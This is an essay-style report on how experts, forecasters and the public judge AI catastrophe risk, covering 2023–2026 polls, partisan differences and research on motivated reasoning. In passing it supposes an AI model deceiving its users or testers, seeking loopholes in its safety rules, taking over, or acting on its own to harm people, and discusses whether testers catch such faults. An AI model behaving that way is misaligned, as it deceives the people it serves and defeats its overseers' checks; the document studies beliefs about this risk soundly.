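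Suppose, for illustration, that the slow scenario corresponds to level 7.5 on Silver's scale and the rapid one to level 9.5. The panel's small rise of 0.20 would then mean that the experts became ten percentage points more confident of rapid progress, and their estimate of catastrophe should have risen by 0.8 percentage points. That rise would be hard to detect in a survey where most people answer 2%, 5% or 10%. So an expert who changed their forecast of AI's importance but not their risk estimate wasn't necessarily evading anything.

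Still, a fivefold difference isn't negligible. People who now think rapid progress much more likely than they did a year ago should be able to say roughly how much their estimate of the risk has risen. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether anything would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that could happen.

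Most superforecasters do expect AI to cause disasters smaller than extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters who give extinction a tiny probability doubt that AI failures will grow large enough to threaten humanity. Given their forecasts of smaller disasters, they can't be assuming that AI will always work or that people will always catch its faults in time.

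The 2% and 10% are close to the unconditional estimates for nearly the same event in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain some of the disagreement between the two groups, but much of it remains. When the organisers told both groups to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters still gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did.

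### Support for slowing down

In the University College London survey, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models. These two results don't establish a trend, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown, and the two groups of respondents may differ.

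Support for a slowdown also doesn't imply a high estimate of the risk. A researcher who accepted the panel's figures of 2% and 10%, and thought a slowdown could bring the 10% closer to 2%, would have a strong reason to support one even without expecting a catastrophe. Someone worried only about jobs or cyberattacks could support it too. And someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

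### Safety leaders in February 2026

People who work on existential risk give very different estimates of its probability. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. Their median date for AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033.

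People who chose this work can be expected to think the risk is high. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos advocating those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had formed their views long before, and that disagreements within the field were part of the reason for the survey. Both accounts can be true, and the survey fairly describes the views of one influential circle, but it is poor evidence about the size of the risk.

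The survey is more useful for comparing timelines with risk within a group whose members all know the arguments. Attendees who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. The risk question also covered disempowerment as well as death. One attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and some attendees didn't regard every kind of disempowerment as a disaster.

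All of these surveys, except possibly the one Sandle describes, predate METR's November 2026 assessment of faster progress at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to that assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thought that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. As with the converts of 2023, these reactions can't show how typical Patel and Christiano are. Asking the panel the question about catastrophe a second time could show this.

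## Public opinion, 2023 to 2026

Between 2025 and 2026, the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel hardly changed their forecast of AI's importance, but that forecast doesn't measure how afraid people are. To find out whether fear has grown, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that long series of this kind are rare for AI.

### The same question since 2023

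The best polling series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the answers of 20,810 adults that April. YouGov asked again in November 2023, and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give later results from smaller samples. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey with the same wording.

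| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

About as many Americans were worried in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, but the share fell by ten points and recovered in between. The last few polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for a difference between two of them is about 5.7 points (4 × √2). The rise from 43% to 45% is within that margin, and the six-point rise in spring 2025 barely exceeds it. The fall after April 2023 is too large to be sampling error.

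News coverage is a more likely explanation for the fall in worry than AI's abilities alone, which improved a great deal over the same period. The April 2023 poll came less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, when extinction was suddenly in the news.

The most similar series from another country is British. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival jumped that year, after six years of tracking. The British question is about top threats and the American one is about concern, so the levels can't be compared, but worry rose in Britain the same year ChatGPT and the warnings about extinction became famous.

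At least some Americans who worry about extinction from AI didn't reach that view through the usual argument, which starts from the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28% expected it to be better in ten years. For translation, the figure fell from 47% now to 45% in ten years. Since 45% were concerned about extinction, a fair number must have been worried without expecting AI to outdo scientists within a decade. They may expect it later, because 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so eventually.

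### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is hard to see in national figures. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national total, an increase that a poll of 1,100 people can easily miss.

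People's politics barely predicted how they would answer this question in 2023, but predicted it somewhat by 2026. Both political groups saw the same progress in AI. If they had been responding only to that progress, and in the same way, both groups' answers should have shifted. So at least one group was responding to something else, or the groups were interpreting the same events differently.

One difference between liberals and conservatives is whom they trust. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The conservatives' response may be rational, since someone who thinks company bosses would issue such warnings whether or not they were true should treat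 them as almost no evidence. But people may also decide whom to trust by which political side a person seems to be on, and polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, which encourages his supporters to dismiss them too and his opponents to take them seriously. But a smaller partisan gap existed before his best-known remarks, which date from September 2026. In March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race.

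Experience with AI is a less promising explanation. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. But in 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI often were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used it. If that pattern still held, conservatives should be more worried than liberals. The pattern may have changed, though, and using AI may not have caused the worry in the first place.

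YouGov also polled different people each time. Some of the change could come from people who now call themselves liberal and didn't in 2023, though this probably can't account for 19 points. The figure for conservatives stayed at 44%, but many of them could have become more worried while as many others became less worried.

None of this shows which group reasoned badly. Liberals may have noticed evidence that conservatives ignored. They may equally have come to dislike AI for political reasons and become more willing to believe the worst about it, in which case conservatives had no particular reason to change their views.

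Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. Its model, which combined political alignment with several other personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation between people. Americans differ more by party on regulation than on whether AI will be harmful. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country over ten years, while 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

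### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

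That estimate is far above the 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. It comes from one man, but he is an insider with no obvious wish to embarrass his employer. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Trump had said the day before that he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing to China.

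Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk very small or zero. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but the "almost certain" group was split evenly between the two.

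CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), dated 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. The claim that AI will harm people is much weaker than the claim that it will kill everyone. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

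We can't tell whether the warnings changed minds without knowing what people thought beforehand. SmarterArticles writes that the September week "did move the numbers". The nearest earlier figure it gives is 53%, from a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, but that poll asked a different question. In early summer 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a figure about half as large, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

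| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
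| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The three polls from before Coxon's resignation already differ by 26 points, so comparing one of them with a single later poll is not a valid way to measure change. Comparing the 27% with the 73% would suggest that fear nearly tripled over the summer, while comparing the 53% with the 63% would suggest a modest rise.

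Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is evidence against a general swing in opinion, but people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes worry as increasing in a poll from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction, judging by YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the week of the warnings.

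Worry about AI in general had also been growing for years. In a June survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. The September reading could therefore have been high even without a resignation.

I suspect that fear of extinction did rise that month, but that most of the fear the September polls measured predated the rise. YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives can't confirm this, because it measures the change since 2023, not since the week before Coxon resigned. A similar rise in the spring of 2023 faded within two years, so this one could too.

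### How wording produces agreement

The Quinnipiac statement is very easy to accept, because anyone who can't rule out that a future AI might threaten human survival, including most sceptics, can agree that it "could potentially" do so. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to report how likely they think extinction is, and others to report how bad they think it would be, which nearly everyone agrees on.

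The Politico question has a different weakness. Its headline figure depends on which answers are counted: 63% if "moderate" is included, but 37% if only "significant" and "almost certain" are. Someone who has never thought about the subject may well choose "moderate" because it sounds like a sensible middle option.

Even "likely" doesn't mean much when a pollster offers a list of possible causes of extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Many people probably read "somewhat likely" as "I can imagine it", since it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expect aliens to kill everyone.

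Asking people for a probability instead of a verbal rating helps a little. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 2% chance, the public's median in the survey for the 2022 tournament, could honestly say that they are concerned or that they see a moderate risk. But the numbers in that survey turned out to be fragile too. Pollsters can at least specify a period, as Rethink Priorities (2023) did when it asked 2,444 adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years. If the question doesn't specify one, a person who expects AI to end humanity in the year 3000 gives the same answer as Hubinger.

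The answer choices also affect how many people seem to want a pause. Politico asked whether AI was "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the benefits. Respondents chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. The wording differs in other ways too, but a good part of the support for a pause seems to come from people who would choose a milder option if the poll offered one.

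### Two tests of persuasion

Polls taken at different times can't show that an argument changed people's minds. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, came closer to showing this in June 2023, when its audience voted before and after a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards. The organisers count the side that gains votes as the winner, so the sceptics won.

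The narrow win proves little. A net change of three points could mean that 3% of the audience switched sides, or that 20% switched one way and 17% the other. The motion did not specify a probability, so a listener whose estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 3% could still have voted that AI poses a threat. The listeners had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Still, the result fits the forecasting tournament, where months of argument by better-informed people also moved the average very little.

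Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described in the opening section, are a better test because they randomly assigned people to read different headlines. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this finding for individuals, but for institutions it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that the agendas of influential bodies can make documented harms less visible.

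In YouGov's polls, other worries rose along with fear of extinction, which is rough evidence from outside the laboratory that this fear doesn't crowd them out. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%, the share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about growing dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. The same news may have caused all three increases. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar argument about AI hype, suggesting that ChatGPT may have increased both investment in AI and talk of extinction.

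More Americans also worry about present harms than about extinction. In spring 2026, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 18% about the end of the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, after weeks of headlines about AI killing everyone, 52% were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### Worry without action

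In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, so most of the voters who named AI had other reasons.

SmarterArticles finds the same gap in protest turnout. A London protest in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety, drew about 300 people. The article also notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup survey that March. That omission is weaker evidence than it seems if people could only rate the worries on Gallup's list, since they would have had no chance to mention AI.

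One explanation is that many people don't hold the belief very firmly. Their answer to a poll has no consequences for them, and it may be the first time they have considered the question. The Annenberg survey interviewed most of the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The average expectation of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people had learned something in between, and others probably just answered differently on a different day.

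But inaction doesn't prove that people are insincere. Someone who gave up chatbots would lose a tool that 85% of users in the Yahoo poll found at least somewhat helpful, and wouldn't measurably reduce the risk. A voter who thinks AI might kill everyone can still put healthcare and inflation first, especially if no candidate offers a believable way to prevent it. The 70% who thought nuclear weapons might well wipe out humanity also carried on with their daily lives. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and works at a company building the technology, though he can say his job is to make it safer.

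People do seem to act on AI when it affects where they live. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The surveys were only a few months apart, and what people expected AI to do to the country had not changed. A data centre is visible, it might raise the electricity bill, and neighbours can sometimes stop it. Similarly, voters in Jain's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

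Jain expects opinion about the larger danger to stay theoretical until something happens, and compares it with opinion about abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, a serious accident could lead many people who are now only worried to vote on the issue. Cappelen and colleagues also think a ban would become more likely after such an accident.

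## Experiments on how people respond to unwelcome evidence

Whether an AI accident would change people's minds depends partly on how they react to evidence they don't want to believe. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with topics such as capital punishment, gun laws and caffeine. Their best-known result was that people on opposite sides of an issue disagree more after seeing the same evidence, but later experiments have mostly contradicted it.

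### Capital punishment, 1979 and after

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people accept evidence they agree with at face value and examine other evidence critically. They chose 48 Stanford students with strong views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't.

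The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study on their side 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out two weaknesses in the original study. The students estimated their own change of mind, and no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found the same polarisation. The study also had no control group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got almost the same results. But those 118 were part of a larger experiment, in which 686 people (a count corrected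 in the paper's *Errata*) read randomly chosen combinations of studies. People who read two studies in favour of the death penalty ended up more supportive of it than people who read two against, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

The opponents' figure is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't react against unwelcome studies than that they accept them. Kuhn and Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence sometimes polarises people, but not often.

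### What a motive can do

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gave the standard account of how wishes affect beliefs. People who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. But they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case they think would persuade a neutral observer, and they abandon it if the evidence against it is strong enough.

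A supporter of the death penalty may distrust a study because its result is unwelcome or because it conflicts with everything else they have read, and it is hard to tell which. Kunda separated these explanations by asking people to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's responses did not differ in this way, though they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. In a similar experiment, readers with a motive to reject a study rated its methods lower but could still tell its stronger points from its weaker ones.

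*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Some of this extra scrutiny is sensible, because surprising claims deserve more checking. It becomes a bias when people check unwelcome claims more closely than equally surprising welcome ones.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to justify their judgments to others. This happened only if they learned of the requirement before seeing the evidence. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had to explain their reasoning at every stage, so conditions were fairly good for careful reasoning, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

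### The missing backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for this now famous "backfire effect" with about 10,100 people across 52 political issues. One of their first 36 corrections seemed to backfire, but they found no consistent backfire effect. They told Poynter (2016) that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that embarrassed the other party, so party loyalty did influence how much people changed their beliefs.

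Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that opposed groups generally change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax, while a control group read nothing. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a separate sample of journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, though the increase among Democrats could be due to chance. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, so "about the same amount" overstates the similarity, but neither group moved away from the article's position.

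Such effects are usually small, around five percentage points, and only a third to a half remains after ten days. Coppock's main exception is information about which groups support a policy. This information can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, which could help explain why liberals and conservatives now answer YouGov's extinction question so differently.

These results are evidence against the idea that arguing with sceptics, or with people who expect catastrophe, only hardens their views. But it is normal for someone to read one good article and barely change their mind. A sceptic who starts near zero could double the odds they give to catastrophe and still tick the same box on a seven-point scale.

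Even people with unusual and strongly held beliefs respond to facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with an AI. The AI still persuaded people when the researchers removed its appearance of neutrality or cut about half of its words. It was much less persuasive when it couldn't use evidence or reasoning. People whose beliefs were closely tied to their social lives also changed their minds substantially. However, the AI could often cite facts that refuted a claim about the past, and nobody has such facts about what a superintelligence will do.

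### How rational people can move apart

If two people give a piece of evidence the same likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule moves their beliefs in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, prove that two rational people can have ratios on opposite sides of 1, and so update in opposite directions, when the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

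In their example, Alice gives an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. Bob gives a 20% chance that it deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts think so. They agree that if most experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of finding the truth. If most experts are wrong, the experts' bias leaves each study with only a 50% chance.

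Alice and Bob then read two studies, the first finding no deterrence and the second finding it. The chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. For Alice, this gives

P(these results if the death penalty deters) = 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

P(these results if it doesn't) = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

Her likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her probability rises from 80% to 88%. Bob's ratio is the inverse, so his probability falls from 20% to 12%. Each thought most experts disagreed with them, and the conflicting studies gave them a reason to trust the experts less.

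When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random, the beliefs of perfect reasoners moved further apart in 5–12% of trials, depending on the set-up. So divergence alone doesn't show that people are biased.

They apply the idea to an experiment by Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it wasn't. People read the results of AI safety tests in much the same way. Suppose testers catch a model deceiving its users and the developers fix it. An optimist and a pessimist might agree on the chance of such a catch in each of four cases:

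| | Testers catch most faults | Testers miss most faults |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight will hold | 60% | 10% |
| Oversight will fail | 30% | 30% |

(The figures are invented. The 10% is low because oversight that misses most faults will hold only if there are few faults to find.)

If the optimist is 90% sure that testers catch most faults, learning that they caught this one would lower the optimist's probability that oversight will fail from 10% to about 6%. If the pessimist is 90% sure that testers miss most faults, the same news would raise theirs from 50% to 67%. Neither has made a mistake, but researchers could narrow their disagreement about the testers, without resolving any question about superintelligence, by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the testers find.

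It is less clear that real people polarise for reasons like these. Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a medical puzzle in which conflicting test results should have made some of them more certain of their first diagnosis. Of those told that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that hint, the most common response was to become less certain. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, a 2025 replication by Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, found that people polarised less than an ideal reasoner would.

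Gelpí and colleagues then told half of 1,206 people that one explanation of a local problem, such as an acidic lake, would raise their taxes by 5%. This didn't detectably change how they responded to the test results. Avoiding an imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with protecting a career, so the result doesn't rule out that stronger interests bias how people respond to evidence. There were hints that the stakes affected what people believed before they saw any test results, an effect that would be harder to notice in an argument about AI.

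Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under the usual Bayesian assumptions, rational people can't polarise in a direction they could have predicted. If Alice knew beforehand that she would read one study on each side, she should have moved to 88% before reading either. Yet people can often predict such changes. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* notes that people sort themselves into like-minded groups and their beliefs then drift in a predictable direction. Someone about to join an AI company, or a campaign against one, can guess fairly well how their view of the risk will change. Dorst thinks even predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to give up some of the standard assumptions to argue this.

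### Experts whose forecasts fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political and economic forecasts from 284 experts, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose forecasts failed rarely said that their theory was wrong. They had a stock of defences, and people in the AI debate use or could use most of them:

| Defence | Example from the AI debate | What would make it fair |
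|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | Simon's chess prediction came true 30 years late | A date, set in advance, after which the forecaster gives up |
| It almost happened | Someone fixed a dangerous fault before it did harm | Evidence that a small change would have let the harm happen |
| The conditions weren't met | Governments heeded the warning | Conditions written down beforehand |
| Unlikely things happen | Superforecasters gave an AI olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance | A good record over many forecasts |
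| It was the right mistake to make | Overestimating a catastrophe is safer than ignoring it | Nothing, if the question is how likely the catastrophe is |

Each defence is sometimes true, so Tetlock also asked some experts beforehand how probable an outcome was if their own theory was right, and how probable it was if a rival theory was right. These answers determine how much an expert should change their mind afterwards. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than their answers implied they should, while those who turned out to be right came closer to the implied amount. This is better evidence of bias than the defences themselves, because the experts had set the standard.

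A field can also change without its leaders changing their minds. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while other researchers published about 8% more. Papers by newcomers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

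The study counts papers, so it can't show that the eminent scientists were stubborn. Outsiders may have stayed away out of respect, or because a close-knit group made the field hard to enter. But the study does show that a field's direction can depend on who is in it as well as on the evidence. In a field growing as fast as AI, newcomers could change that direction while the eminent scientists are still alive.

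### The flood that didn't come

People who compare AI warnings to failed prophecies often cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers in December 1954. The book reported that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and began looking for converts. Coppock quotes its thesis as a forceful early statement of the backlash idea.

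Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archives. He argues that the group was already seeking converts before the date, that it soon broke up, and that Martin took back her prediction. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Martin went on to teach about messages from other beings for decades, so she did not become a sceptic. But the study is poor evidence about believers in general, because its observers helped cause the events it describes.

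Martin's case was never very similar to warnings about AI. She predicted a particular flood on a particular night, while most people who warn about AI give probabilities spread over decades. This makes their forecasts harder to refute, but it also gives them less reason for a crisis of faith. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after slower progress and earlier after faster progress, which doesn't resemble either version of the Martin story.

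### Interests on both sides

The main interests that could bias people in the AI debate can each pull either way:

| Interest | Could lead someone to play the risk down | Could lead someone to play it up |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shares or a salary that depend on AI growing quickly | Grants and jobs in AI safety, or a product that sells by sounding powerful |
| Status | A reputation for seeing through hype | A reputation for seeing the danger first |
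| Group loyalty | Friends who admire technology, or who distrust the companies selling it | Friends who treat concern about AI as a sign of good judgment |
| Dread | The thought is too painful to accept | A frightening story is easy to picture and hard to forget |
| A momentous cause | Building the machine that cures every disease | Saving humanity from it |

Turing's "heads in the sand" objection and Bengio's account of himself both belong in the dread category. Nobody has measured how strongly any of these interests affects beliefs about AI risk, and a long list of interests on one side doesn't show that side is more biased. Kahan warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and that we may notice it only in people who disagree with us.

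The most common accusation about money is that talk of extinction serves AI companies by making their products sound powerful, which attracts investors. It may also lead to safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It may distract people from harms the companies are already causing, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of that among the public.

There are several good replies. Wiener and Good made the argument for risk decades before any of these companies existed. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely about the risk, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, which is odd for a company hoping to profit from such rules. A company would also presumably prefer customers to think its product is both powerful and safe, so it has reasons to play down the risk as well as to play it up.

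The replies don't rule out that some companies exaggerate the danger. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. But if executives would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives listeners no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

A person's interests matter more when we have to take their word for something. Anyone can check Bengio's argument that an AI might look for loopholes in its safety rules, and his hopes and fears don't affect whether it is sound. Outsiders can't check Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in the same way, because it depends on his judgment and on what he has seen at Anthropic, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by giving it. The same applies to a researcher at an AI company who says the risk is negligible.

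### How to tell bias from good reasons

A person can rate unwelcome studies lower without being biased. Lord and colleagues accepted that we may reasonably doubt a report of a miraculous cure for cancer. In their view, the students went wrong afterwards, when they used evidence they had already judged by their beliefs to strengthen those same beliefs. An optimist about AI makes this mistake by dismissing an alarming test because they think AI is probably safe, and then counting the lack of convincing alarming tests as further evidence of safety. A pessimist makes it by dismissing an AI's good behaviour as pretence, and then counting that pretence as further evidence of danger.

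To test for this, experimenters could ask AI researchers to read how a safety test worked and rate its method. They would then tell a random half that the model had deceived its testers and the other half that it had not, and ask everyone to rate the method again. Some change in the ratings would be reasonable, since a surprising result can be a sign of a faulty test. So the important comparison would be between people who gave the same risk estimate beforehand but had different stakes in the answer, like the men and women in Kunda's caffeine study. That comparison would be imperfect, because people with different beliefs choose different employers.

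Tetlock's method needs only a written record. Christiano used something like it when he wrote in 2022 how an AI gold medal would change his other forecasts. If more people did the same for results about deception, oversight and attempts to gain power, readers could compare how they said they would respond with how they did. Someone who keeps their view after saying the result wouldn't change it has been consistent. It would be a bad sign if they found a new reason to keep it only after seeing the result.

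### The missing experiments on AI risk

Very little of this research is about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median probability of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. This could be because they had heard the arguments before or because their minds were closed.

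The survey had no control group, and the evidence was hardly unwelcome to an audience that started at 50%. People also answered at the event, and if the effect faded as quickly as those in Coppock's experiments, only seven to ten of the 20 points would be left ten days later. At the Munk debate in 2023, by contrast, the audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, so the result may depend a lot on the speakers.

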